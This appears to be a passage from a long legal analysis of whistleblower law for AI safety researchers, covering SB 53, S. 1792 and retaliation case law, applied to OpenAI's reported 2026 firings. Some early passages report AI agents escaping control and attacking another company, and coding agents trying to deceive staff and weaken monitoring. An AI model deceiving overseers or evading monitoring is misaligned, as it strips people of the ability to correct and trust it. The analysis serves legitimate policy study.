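OpenAI is a large frontier developer, so SB 53 applied to it when it fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Korbak and Balesni have a good argument that they were covered employees, because both worked on whether people can catch a model hiding its plans. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring is one of the law's four types of critical safety incident. Korbak's work on METR's Hugging Face inquiry strengthens his argument. Their job descriptions would help to settle whether they were covered. Less is public about Wang's duties, and she would have to show that they included this kind of risk.

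Balesni says he discussed his proposal about opaque model designs with a board member and a senior executive. The executive would qualify as a recipient if he or she had authority over Balesni, or was a covered employee with authority to act on the problem. The board member probably qualifies too, because SB 53 sends employees' anonymous reports to directors, which suggests legislators considered directors proper recipients of such concerns.

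What Balesni told them matters more. A proposal that AI companies in general should keep their models' reasoning readable is policy advice. To be protected, it would have to show a specific danger: which OpenAI model was involved, how it might escape control or carry out a cyberattack, and why more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, was a foreseeable result. The Hugging Face incident would help him because OpenAI's agents had already escaped and attacked another company. If he warned that the next model could do this on a larger scale while its reasoning was harder to read, he may well have had reasonable cause. Neither he nor OpenAI has published the proposal.

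According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI reported on 20 October, after the dismissals, that agents doing internal coding work had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring. Balesni might have feared something like this. The report makes his worry look more reasonable in hindsight, but a court would ask what he had grounds to believe when he spoke.

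Balesni and Korbak could instead try to show that they had reported a breach of the statute. Korbak warned colleagues that METR would see too little. SB 53 requires a company to describe in its framework how it uses outside assessors, and then to follow the framework, but it does not specify how much access assessors must have. His warning would count only if he reasonably believed that OpenAI was giving METR less access than it had promised in its framework, and if he gave the warning to someone on the statute's list. Other OpenAI employees reportedly told executives that the company's oversight of model testing was weak. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report of 29 September that executives dismissed those warnings to keep releases on schedule. These warnings described a violation if OpenAI had promised the missing oversight in its framework.

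Because Greenblatt was neither an official nor anyone's manager at OpenAI, SB 53 does not protect the messages to him, even if Balesni's draft described a catastrophic danger. If OpenAI had approved the exchange, that would help Balesni show that he broke no company rule, but SB 53 still would not protect the draft.

The researchers' strongest claim under SB 53 would therefore rest on the warnings they gave inside OpenAI, while the company would cite the messages as its reason for firing them. They would need the text of their warnings, the names of those who received them, and proof that the people who decided to fire them knew about the warnings and acted partly because of them.

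### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A broader bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), is pending in Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53, section 1107.1 | S. 1792 (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
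| Danger that breaks no law | Not covered | Covered if it results from a catastrophic risk | Covered if the danger is substantial and specific and the company fails to respond appropriately |
| Poor security against theft | Covered if it breaks a law | Covered if it breaches SB 53 or creates a catastrophic danger | Covered if someone could acquire state-of-the-art AI as a result |
| Recipients outside the company | Government and law enforcement agencies, and public bodies holding an inquiry | The Attorney General and federal authorities | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
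| Trade-secret exception | Yes | No | No, but the disclosure must be a "lawful act" |
| Forced arbitration | No ban | No ban | Banned |

The danger may be to public safety, public health or national security, and the bill sets no minimum number of deaths. LawAI regards the coverage of dangers as the bill's most important feature, because it would protect people who can't point to any violation. The senior executive's child-safety concerns could qualify if she reasonably believed that OpenAI was failing to deal with a substantial and specific danger. The bill would protect her as long as she reasonably believed that the company already knew of the danger or should already have acted, even if the company objected that it had no chance to respond before her first warning.

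A separate clause of S. 1792 covers security lapses that could let a person or a foreign country obtain advanced AI. Aschenbrenner's memo to the board fits this clause almost exactly, and an employee in his position would not have to identify a law that the weak security had broken. S. 1792 would still not protect him for sharing the planning notes, because he sent them to outside researchers, and the bill protects reports only to officials, Congress, supervisors and colleagues with authority to act.

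OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers S. 1792 to SB 53 because S. 1792 covers more people and more kinds of disclosure while still guarding employers' legitimate interests. The bill does protect employers by limiting who can receive a disclosure and requiring that the employee's act be lawful. The second requirement could cause trouble because the federal immunity from trade-secret claims covers reports of a suspected violation of law. A researcher who includes a trade secret in a report of a danger that breaks no law may not be immune. Her employer could then argue that her disclosure was unlawful and that S. 1792 did not protect it. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to anything the bill allows people to report.

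An employee would first complain to the Department of Labor, under the procedure that already applies to airline whistleblowers. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court for a jury trial. The bill allows up to six years to sue, or three from when she learned the key facts. But the airline procedure gives her only 90 days to make the first complaint, so the bill's longer deadlines would probably help only employees who had complained in time.

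An employee who won her case could get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Her employer could not rely on a contract in which she had waived these rights or agreed in advance to arbitrate. A state would find it difficult to ban such arbitration agreements, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides most state limits on them. In disputes over alleged leaks, the arbitration ban could matter as much as the money, since a public trial might reveal the policies, messages and investigation records that outsiders lack in the OpenAI cases.

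Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (Koch founded AIWI) support the bill but point out that it helps people who have already spoken without punishing companies that have staff sign gagging agreements. A government audit in March 2026 found that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know that. The SEC already punishes such agreements in securities cases under Rule 21F-17, with a penalty of $18 million in one case. SB 53 bans them for covered employees, so on this point it is stronger than the federal bill.

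Sayidali and colleagues also want protection for unpaid testers and academics, who can lose access to a model when they find something its developer dislikes. Staff at private AI companies often can't sell their shares except in sales that the company arranges, which gives it power over them even after they leave. S. 1792 forbids discrimination in "post-employment" terms, and a court might well apply this to a company that cancelled vested shares or shut a critic out of a sale, but Sayidali and colleagues would prefer the bill to cover these cases explicitly. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) also proposes injunctions and protection for some disclosures to the public. Of these changes, only the protection for public disclosures might help someone who had gone to a reporter.

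### The bill's progress in Congress

S. 1792 went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman later in 2025 to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence policy bill. Congress treats that bill as must-pass, so the amendment was the proposal's best chance of a vote. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extended protection to contractors, but the 2025 text of S. 1792 already included them.

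Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that in late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that any one senator can stop by objecting. The bill did not pass. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, but it is unclear whether Grassley's was one of them.

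S. 1792 was still pending on 5 November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December, and much of the argument was about chip exports to China. It is uncertain whether the final version will include the whistleblower amendment. If it does not, and S. 1792 does not pass separately before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the sponsors of S. 1792 will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, which need not hurt the bill's chances, since three of its six original sponsors are Democrats.

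Other federal proposals could weaken SB 53. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which includes its own whistleblower protections. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would have overridden SB 53 by name. After critics objected, the company said it would revise the wording. Trahan has been reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it overrides only state laws that are less strict.

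If Congress overrode the duties in SB 53 but left the Labor Code sections alone, covered employees could still report a catastrophic danger. They could no longer make most reports of violations, because companies would have few state duties left to break. Staff outside the safety teams also depend on those duties to bring many AI complaints under section 1102.5.

### New York, the European Union and the United Kingdom

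New York's Labor Law 740 would help someone who had warned her managers about a serious danger that was neither illegal nor catastrophic. It protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and LawAI notes that harm to a single person can be enough. It also covers independent contractors. An employee may report to a supervisor or a public body, but she must usually make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body. Outside researchers and private evaluators are not public bodies, so a person fired for messages like Balesni's would have no better claim in New York based on the messages alone.

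The European Union's whistleblower directive could protect an employee who goes to the press. It covers people who publicly disclose a breach of certain EU laws if they first reported it to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. The AI Act extends this protection to breaches of its own rules. A person who meets the conditions is not liable for revealing a trade secret if she had reasonable grounds to think that revealing it was necessary to expose the breach. But the directive defines public disclosure as putting information in the public domain, which does not include sending a confidential message to an outside expert. An employee could therefore have more protection for telling a newspaper than for asking the expert's opinion.

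British law comes closest to protecting talks with an outside evaluator, which matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker may report that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if nobody has broken a law, provided she reasonably believes the report is in the public interest. If her employer has authorised a procedure for raising such concerns with an outsider, the Act treats a report made through that procedure as a report to the employer. A lab that told its staff to take safety concerns to METR could be liable for firing someone who did so. But if the procedure required an approved messaging system and she used Signal, the company could argue that she had lost this protection.

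## How a court decides the real reason for a dismissal

An employee who shows that the law protected her report must still show that the report contributed to her dismissal. Few employers admit that it did. The company will usually cite misconduct, such as a leak, and a judge or jury must decide what part the misconduct and the report each played.

### Pretext and mixed motive

A stated reason can be true and still be a pretext. Suppose half of a research team uses Signal for work, against company rules, and managers have known this for a year. One member complains to a regulator, and the company fires her for using Signal. She did break the rule, but the company had tolerated the same conduct from her colleagues, so the breach does not explain why it fired her.

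If investigators misread the evidence and the company fires someone because it sincerely believes they leaked, that mistaken belief is the real reason for the dismissal, not a pretext.

In a mixed-motive dismissal, a lawful and an unlawful reason both contribute to the decision. For example, managers may resent an employee's report to the authorities and also be alarmed that she sent a confidential document to an outsider. Leopold Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI gave him several reasons for his dismissal, one of them connected with his security memo to the board. If his account is right, there was no single true reason for a court to find.

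### The two-step test

Section 1102.6 of California's Labor Code sets out a two-step test for whistleblower cases, which legislators wrote in 2003 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The employee must first prove, on the balance of probabilities, that her protected disclosure was a contributing factor in the dismissal. This means it played some part in the decision, even if other reasons mattered more.

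If she proves that, the employer can still win with the same-decision defence. It must show that it would have fired her "for legitimate, independent reasons" even if she had never made the disclosure. The standard is clear and convincing evidence, which in California means the employer must show that its claim is highly probable. SB 53 repeats both steps for covered employees, according to the text on FindLaw.

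The gap between the two standards of proof can decide a case. Courts do not put numbers on these standards, but suppose jurors think there is a 55% chance that an employee's report contributed to her firing, and a 70% chance that the company would have fired her without it. She has met her burden and the company has probably not met its own, so she wins even though the jurors think she would probably have been fired anyway.

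For years many courts overlooked section 1102.6 and used an older test, until Wallen Lawson's case ended that practice. Lawson looked after PPG's paint products in Lowe's stores in Southern California. He said his supervisor ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to shades customers had not asked for, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. He made two anonymous complaints to PPG's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG eventually told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Lawson was also missing sales targets and scoring badly in reviews. Some months later PPG fired him on the recommendation of the supervisor and the supervisor's boss.

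The federal trial judge used the test from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, a 1973 US Supreme Court discrimination case. Under that test, the employee first shows that she did something the law protects, that the employer punished her, and that the two are linked. The employer then gives a legitimate reason, and the employee must prove that this reason is a pretext. PPG cited Lawson's poor results. The judge thought Lawson had too little evidence of pretext and ruled against him without a trial.

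In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022), a unanimous California Supreme Court held that section 1102.6 had replaced the older *McDonnell Douglas* test for whistleblower retaliation claims. Under the older test, a court assumes that the employer had a single reason and decides whether it was genuine. Lawson could fail that test even if his complaints had helped to get him fired, because his poor results were real. Under section 1102.6, he could accept that PPG cared about his results and still win by proving that it was also punishing him for his complaints.

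PPG warned that this would send too many meritless claims to trial. Kruger answered that an employer can use the same-decision defence to end a case before trial, and that a company unhappy with the first step should raise it with the legislature. The ruling did not decide whether PPG had retaliated. According to the National Law Review's *California Supreme Court Ruling Affords Whistleblowers Greater Protection from Retaliation*, the case went back to the trial court for a decision under the right standard.

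The change helps employees most when the employer's accusation is true, as with a researcher who really did send out a confidential draft. An employee who can prove that she leaked nothing gains less, since she might have shown pretext under the old test too. Soon after *Lawson*, the change helped Arnold Scheer, a doctor who alleged that the University of California had retaliated against him for raising concerns about patient safety and mismanagement. He had lost before trial, but an appeal court revived his case because the judge had applied the wrong standard, according to Proskauer's *Scheer v. The Regents of the Univ. of Cal* (2022).

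### When the employer would have done the same anyway

An employer that proves the same-decision defence wins outright. D'Andre Lampkin, a Los Angeles sheriff's deputy, questioned a man in a parked car who turned out to be a retired deputy. Lampkin told his supervisor that the man had tried to use his connections in the department to get rid of him. He said the man's friends then retaliated in several ways, including a suspension and a search of Lampkin's home. A jury found that Lampkin's report was a factor in how the department treated him, but awarded him nothing because it also found that the department would have acted the same way without the report.

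The trial judge still ordered the county to pay $400,000 towards Lampkin's legal fees. The California Court of Appeal reversed that order in *Lampkin v. County of Los Angeles* (2025), because the law gives fees only to an employee who brings a "successful action", and Lampkin had obtained no relief. In *Ververka v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2024), another panel had refused even to declare formally that the employer had retaliated against an employee in the same position.

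California's discrimination law is more favorable to employees on this point. An employer that would have made the same decision without discriminating pays no damages, but a court may still order it to change its practices and pay the employee's legal fees. The California Supreme Court allowed fees because an employee who sues usually knows only about the bad motive and cannot tell whether the employer had another reason that was sufficient by itself. The same is true of whistleblowers, but the appeal court did not think it could make an exception for them, because section 1102.6 is a complete set of instructions and does not include one.

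In *Ververka*, the court worried that without a full defence, an employer could be liable because of a passing remark that had little to do with the decision. With that defence, however, a company can let a protected report influence a firing and owe the employee nothing. Borkenheim (2025), in *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law*, advises employers to document their reasons, especially when an employee might later claim retaliation. Documents from before the employee's report are much more persuasive than a file the company starts afterwards.

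### Dismissals within 90 days of a report

Since January 2024, the law has made a rebuttable presumption in favour of an employee's claim if her employer acts against her within 90 days of certain protected activity. The court starts by assuming that she is right, and the employer has to answer her claim.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) amended section 1102.5 of the Labor Code but put the presumption in the state's equal pay law and in section 98.6, a broad ban on retaliation. Section 98.6 covers any conduct described in the chapter that begins with section 1101. That chapter includes section 1102.5, so an employee who reports a violation of law can use the presumption under section 98.6. The law firm LCW also reads section 98.6 as covering some whistleblowing of this kind.

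It is less clear how the presumption fits with the two-step test. Farella Braun + Martel's *Navigating California's New Rebuttable Presumption Law* treats it as a substitute for the employee's opening case, after which the employer gives a reason and the employee must prove that reason is a pretext. This order of proof comes from *McDonnell Douglas*, which the California Supreme Court rejected for section 1102.5 claims, though it might suit a separate claim under section 98.6. Under section 1102.5, the presumption would fit more naturally at the first step. The court would presume that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer would have to rebut this or prove the same-decision defence.

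The presumption's effect depends largely on how easily an employer can rebut it. California law has a weak kind of presumption, which disappears once the other side produces contrary evidence, and a strong kind, which the other side must disprove. The 2023 amendment does not specify which kind it created. If it is the weak kind, it may have little effect in a leak case, because the company will nearly always have some evidence of a leak. *Whistleblower Retaliation in California*, published by Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, a firm that defends employers, summarises an article predicting that the presumption and *Lawson* together will make these cases harder for employers.

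The presumption probably does not cover every SB 53 claim. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) put its whistleblower rules in a new Chapter 5.1, while section 98.6, as amended in 2023, refers only to Chapter 5. SB 53 also contains no presumption of its own. A researcher who reports that her company broke SB 53 can also sue under section 1102.5 and so benefit from section 98.6. One who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law would have to rely on a vague phrase in section 98.6 about "any rights afforded" to employees, and may well fail. Even without the presumption, she can ask a jury to draw its own conclusions from the timing, as can someone fired on day 91.

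### Honest mistakes and fair investigations

A company that fired the wrong person may say that it honestly believed the accusation. In discrimination cases, California courts generally ask whether the employer believed its stated reason, and a sincere mistake can be a defence. The same logic should apply to whistleblowers, because a manager who sincerely but wrongly believes an employee leaked information may not care about her report to the authorities. If OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni only because it ran its investigation badly, as he partly hoped, it treated him unfairly but did not retaliate.

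A company may sincerely believe that an employee leaked a secret and also want to punish her for going to a regulator. In that case, its belief is not a complete defense, and it would have to prove that it would have fired someone else on the same evidence.

*Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998), which employers sometimes cite on this point, concerns a different kind of claim, breach of an implied contract to dismiss only for good cause. An insurance brokerage fired Ralph Cotran, a senior executive, after two women at the company accused him of sexual harassment. He denied it and sued. The trial judge told the jury to decide whether he had harassed the women, and the jury found for Cotran. The California Supreme Court held that the jury should instead have decided whether the company had reached its conclusion in good faith and on reasonable grounds, after an appropriate investigation that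 gave Cotran notice of the accusation and a chance to respond.

Under *Cotran*, a jury does not retry the facts of a dismissal if the employer investigated them fairly. The rule applies only where the employer has agreed not to dismiss without good cause. If an at-will employee sues for retaliation, a poor investigation is only evidence of motive. Jurors may suspect that a company that never asked for her side did not much care whether the accusation was true.

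Tomek Korbak says OpenAI never told him what he was accused of telling METR, or when. If that is right and he had a contract that required good cause for dismissal, he could argue that the company denied him proper notice of the accusation. If he was an at-will employee, he could use the same fact only to cast doubt on OpenAI's motive.

### Lying to investigators

An investigation can give an employer a new reason to dismiss someone. In *McGrory v. Applied Signal Technology* (2013), an employee accused her manager, John McGrory, of discriminating against her because of her sex and sexual orientation. The company hired an outside investigator, who cleared him of discrimination but concluded that he had broken other conduct rules and had not been cooperative or truthful. The company fired him. A California appeal court ruled for the company without a trial, holding that taking part in an internal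 investigation does not protect an employee who misleads it.

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI gave a lack of candour as a reason for firing him. A court assessing such a reason would want to know what the employee was asked. If an investigator asks an employee whether she sent a document to an outsider and she falsely denies it, the company has a strong reason to fire her that has nothing to do with any safety report. If the investigator asks whether she has been talking to the Attorney General and she avoids answering, she is concealing something she had a legal right to do. The company would struggle to show that firing her for the evasion was "independent" of the report.

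### Misconduct the company finds later

After an employee sues, her former employer may search her files and find breaches it did not know about when it dismissed her. Those breaches cannot explain the dismissal. The US Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co.* (1995). Christine McKennon, a 62-year-old secretary, sued a newspaper publisher for age discrimination after it dismissed her. During the case she admitted she had copied confidential financial documents to protect herself in case the company tried to get rid of her.

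The court held that the copying did not defeat her claim, though it could reduce what she won. If the company proved that it would have fired her for the copying alone, she would generally not get her job back, and compensation for her lost pay would stop on the date the company found out. The California Supreme Court took a similar approach to state discrimination claims in *Salas v. Sierra Chemical Co.* (2014). If courts extend this to whistleblower cases, a lab that fires a researcher over her report and discovers two months later that she had leaked information will still be liable, but for less money.

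### Employees who copy documents

McKennon copied files to protect herself, but whistleblowers often copy files because they need proof. Doing so may break a confidentiality agreement, which lets the employer truthfully accuse them of a breach. Charles Erhart, an auditor at the San Diego bank BofI, took that risk, and his dispute with the bank lasted about ten years.

Erhart still had to justify the copying after the 2017 ruling in his case, as the law firm Berger Montague (2017) emphasised. Other courts have been stricter. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), a federal court in Virginia applied California law and held that employees cannot take proprietary documents merely because they might help expose wrongdoing, according to JD Supra.

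The Southern District of California's *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2019) sets out both sides' accounts. Erhart said the bank retaliated once it learned that he might be reporting misconduct to its main regulator. Among other things, he believed that it had withheld information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and that its chief executive was paying other people's cheques into a personal account. The bank said that he was a junior auditor who ran unauthorised "rogue investigations" and used confidential information for personal gain. But its stated reason for dismissing him was that he never came back from medical leave, as Courthouse News' *Whistleblower fired for job abandonment, Axos Bank tells Ninth Circuit* (2025) reports.

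The case went to a three-week trial in spring 2022. The jury decided four claims by Erhart and six by the bank, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California. It found that the bank had broken the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 1102.5 and California public policy by firing him, and awarded him $1 million for emotional distress and harm to his reputation. An order posted by Docket Alarm shows that he could not ask for lost pay because his lawyers had failed to give the bank an estimate of it. He won another $500,000 for defamation. He also defeated all six of the bank's claims, according to a press release from his side, *Whistleblower Wins Jury Verdict Against BofI Federal Bank* (2022).

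A federal appeals court upheld the $1.5 million award in February 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofI Fails to Overturn $1.5 Million to Whistleblowing Auditor* (2025). Hoff (2025) reports in *9th Circ. Backs Ex-Bank Auditor's $1.5M Retaliation Suit Win* that evidence the bank had treated Erhart differently from other workers was enough to support the jury's decision. In July the bank asked the US Supreme Court to undo the award.

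Erhart won, but the bank said it had fired him for abandoning his job, so his case does not settle whether copying files alone would have justified the dismissal.

The copying also led to a second lawsuit. Gregory Garrabrants, the bank's chief executive, sued Erhart in state court for copying Garrabrants's personal financial records, and won. The trial judge ordered Erhart to pay more than $1.3 million of Garrabrants's legal fees, more than the jury in the other case had awarded Erhart for retaliation. An appeal court reversed the judgment in 2023, according to Proskauer's *Garrabrants v. Erhart* (2024). One of the trial judge's errors was to tell jurors that Erhart needed to believe the documents might disappear if he left them where they were.

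Under the reasoning in Erhart's case, a researcher has a fairly good excuse for copying one test report to prove that her company misled the state. She would have a poor excuse for downloading an entire code repository in case it turned out to be useful, and the company could plausibly say that it would fire anyone who did that.

### A report and a leak in the same month

Suppose a safety researcher tells California's Attorney General on 1 June that her company's unreleased model poses a catastrophic danger of the kind SB 53 covers. On 20 June she sends a friend at a rival company a note explaining the model's architecture. The security team finds the note in a routine check, and on 1 July the company fires her for leaking.

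SB 53 protects her report to the Attorney General but not her note to the friend. At the first step, she must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The timing helps her, but she also needs evidence that the people who fired her knew about the report. An email in which the executive who approved the dismissal complains that she "went to the state" would probably be enough for this step, even though the leak was real and serious.

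The company must then prove that it would have fired her for the note alone, which is believable because her friend works for a competitor. Suppose it can also show that it fired three other engineers for sending out architecture notes, and that none of them had ever complained about safety. These engineers are comparators, meaning colleagues who did much the same thing. With that evidence, a jury would probably accept the defence, and she would recover nothing.

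Changing a single fact can change the result:

| Changed fact | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody involved in the dismissal knew about her report | The company wins at the first step | People cannot act on a report they have not heard of |
| The company had only warned the three other engineers | She wins | It is not highly probable that the company would have fired her for the note alone |
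| She sent the note only to the Attorney General, as part of her report | She wins | Firing her for the note means firing her for the report |
| The company found the note in August, after it had fired her | She wins, but may recover less | The note cannot have been a reason for the decision in July |
| Someone else sent the note from her account, and the company honestly blamed her | The company may still win | It may have fired the other engineers on equally strong evidence |
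| She falsely denied sending the note | The company's defence becomes stronger | The lie is a further reason for dismissal, unconnected with the report |

The case is harder if the security team searched her messages because she had gone to the Attorney General. The legal test is what would have happened if she had never made the report. Nobody would have searched her messages, so the company would not have found the note and she would still have her job. The wording of the test therefore favours her, but the company would argue that the leak justifies firing her however it was discovered, and a court may be reluctant to protect someone who gave a valuable secret to a competitor. The company could also defeat her claim by proving that a routine check would have found the note anyway.

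The result could also depend on what she reported. If she told the Attorney General that the company had broken its published safety framework, she could sue under section 1102.5 as well as SB 53 and try to use the 90-day presumption. The company would reply that the trade-secret exception in section 1102.5 covers the note. SB 53 has no such exception, so she would be wise to bring both claims.

### *Chatterjee v. Google*

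Satrajit Chatterjee's case against Google shows how a dispute about AI research can become a whistleblower claim. Chatterjee was a senior engineering manager whose work included evaluating a project that used AI to design computer chip layouts. Google had published a paper promoting the method, but it refused to publish one by Chatterjee and several colleagues that challenged the first paper's findings. The researchers then hoped to take the matter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to PYMNTS's *Google Fires Another AI Researcher*. Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022. It told *The New York Times* that it had "terminated" him "with cause", but did not give details.

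A disagreement about whether a paper is right does not normally involve a violation of law. But in his *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), Chatterjee accused Google of making fraudulent statements about the method and said the company fired him for blowing the whistle on them. He sued under section 1102.5 and for wrongful termination in violation of public policy.

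Google asked the court to throw out these claims. In July 2023 Judge Frederick Chung tentatively refused, according to The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023). He found that Chatterjee had adequately supported his claim that Google fired him for refusing to take part in an illegal act. The judge considered only the allegations, so his ruling did not establish that Google had committed fraud or retaliated. There is no public report of a trial verdict. The case shows that an AI researcher's claim of this kind can survive an early challenge, but not how a jury would weigh the evidence.

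### Arbitration and settlement

Most employment disputes end without a verdict. Some go to private arbitration, where the arbitrator should apply the same two-step test, but the decision does not bind later courts. Even if the arbitrator clearly finds that a lab used a leak as a pretext, the next employee might never hear of it.

Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an arbitration agreement because it is unconscionable, meaning too unfair. Proskauer's *California Employment Law Notes* describes *Velarde v. Monroe Operations* (2025), in which the agreement was one of 31 documents that a new employee had to sign quickly, while a human resources manager waited, before she could start work that day. The court held that the agreement was unconscionable. A senior AI researcher who had weeks to read her contract, and perhaps a lawyer to help her, would find it harder to make that argument.

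Both sides have reasons to settle. The employer avoids a public trial in which it might have to produce its messages, its investigation file and its record of punishing other leaks. The employee avoids years of litigation and the risk of ending up like Lampkin, who proved that his report was a factor but recovered nothing. Settlement agreements often keep the terms secret, and the employer seldom admits fault. In 2021, for example, Google settled with an employee who said it had fired him over activism (Fortune, *Google settles with employee who said he was fired*, 2021). Outsiders can't tell from such a settlement who was right, because a company may pay to end a weak claim as well as a strong one.

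The state can sometimes sue when an employee cannot. California's Labor Commissioner sued over the bartender's dismissal in *Kolla's*. In 2023, a state appeal court held that arbitration agreements signed by Uber and Lyft drivers did not stop the commissioner from suing those companies. A fired researcher who had agreed to arbitrate could therefore complain to the commissioner, who might take her case to a public court.

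## Why an employer might cite a leak instead of the dissent

Most disputes end in a settlement or a private hearing, so outsiders often judge a dismissal by what the company had to gain. Those who are suspicious usually argue that firing someone for dissent can bring a lawsuit and bad publicity, while firing someone for breaching confidentiality is lawful and sounds reasonable. They add that confidentiality rules are so broad that almost anyone has broken one, so a company that wants to get rid of a critic will look for a breach and probably find one.

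Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that a company could use a leak as a pretext. The claim that a particular company did so also assumes that it wanted the critic gone and that nothing more ordinary explains the dismissal.

### Google's dismissals of 2019

On 25 November 2019 Google fired four software engineers: Rebecca Rivers, Laurence Berland, Paul Duke and Sophie Waldman. It told staff that the four had committed "clear and repeated violations" of its data security policies by opening documents outside the scope of their jobs. The engineers said Google had really fired them for organising opposition to its work with US Customs and Border Protection, as Bergen and Eidelson (2019) reported in *Google Employees Fired Amid Activism Plan Federal Labor Complaint*. A spokeswoman replied that Google had not dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that the four had systematically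 opened and shared other employees' work.

Google soon fired a fifth engineer, Kathryn Spiers. The company had hired a consulting firm known for anti-union work, and Spiers had written a pop-up that reminded colleagues of their right to organise when they visited the firm's website. Google said she had abused her access to internal tools.

Both sides could be right about why Google fired the four engineers. According to Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing*, Duke, Waldman and Rivers had found signs in internal documents that Google planned to sign contracts with the border agency. Opening those documents may have broken a security rule, but it was also part of the protest.

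In December 2020 the National Labor Relations Board issued a complaint (an accusation, not a ruling) alleging that Google had illegally fired Berland and Spiers, interrogated staff and enforced some of its rules unfairly, as Bond reported in *Google Illegally Fired and Spied on Workers Who Tried to Organize*. Google said the two had seriously violated its policies and that it was confident in its decision. The board's officials at first rejected the other three engineers' claims, but took them up after President Biden replaced the agency's general counsel.

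The board approved a separate settlement with Berland in July 2021, according to Fortune. The trial opened the next month. A judge who reviewed Google's internal documents found that its director of employment law had described a secret campaign, Project Vivian, as a way to "convince them that unions suck". Google settled with the remaining workers in March 2022, while the two sides were still arguing over whether its legal chief had to testify. None of the engineers Google had fired got their jobs back. Google denied wrongdoing, and the terms stayed secret, Dave and Love reported for Reuters.

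Project Vivian is evidence that Google had a motive to remove organisers, but it does not prove that Google acted on it in these dismissals. Duke said the case depended on whether Google enforced a neutral-looking policy arbitrarily or only against people who organised. The case settled, so no judge ruled on that question.

### What it costs to fire a critic

Employers often risk little legally by firing a critic. Much of what AI safety researchers say has no legal protection, so a company could admit that it fired someone for saying it and owe her nothing. Even when the law protects the employee, the penalty may be modest. The labour board can order an employer to reinstate workers and repay their lost wages, but it cannot impose punitive damages or hold executives personally liable. Veena Dubal, a labour law professor, said of the Google complaint that bad press was about the only thing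 likely to hurt the company. Only a small fraction of federal employees who file retaliation claims win them, according to POGO's whistleblowing guide, *Caught Between Conscience and Career*.

A lawsuit can still hurt a company by forcing it to hand over documents. The workers' lawyer in the Google case thought this was their main advantage, because Google faced an order to produce about 1,500 documents on its anti-union work. Citing a leak does not remove that risk, because an employee who disputes the reason can ask for the same documents.

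Damage to a lab's reputation among its own staff may hurt it more. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that public criticism works partly because companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. Wiblin wants more people to put pressure on AI companies, so he has a reason to think it works. But Google did lose a prominent scientist this way. Samy Bengio resigned in 2021 after the company fired colleagues of his, and Apple then hired him, according to a Reuters item on NDTV's *Margaret Mitchell* page.

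Citing a leak protects a company's reputation only if people believe the allegation. Google had accused one of Bengio's colleagues of breaking its security policies, and Bengio left anyway. When OpenAI fired its three researchers in 2026, thezvi observed that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers rather than the company. He also thought that firing them for safety advocacy would have been "deeply stupid", since OpenAI would lose good researchers and its staff's trust. If OpenAI's executives expected these losses, they had a strong reason to tolerate the criticism, but they may not have expected them or may have been too angry to care.

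### Why a breach of confidentiality is a convenient reason

A documented breach helps an employer in court and can turn colleagues against the person fired. Spiers said that Google's managers had lied about her, which led people to believe she had abused her role, and that the labour board could give her back her job but not her credibility. The same accusation could do even more harm to a safety researcher, whose next employer would have to trust her with secrets. The researcher would also find it hard to defend herself in public, because to show that the information was harmless she might have to reveal it, which would be another breach.

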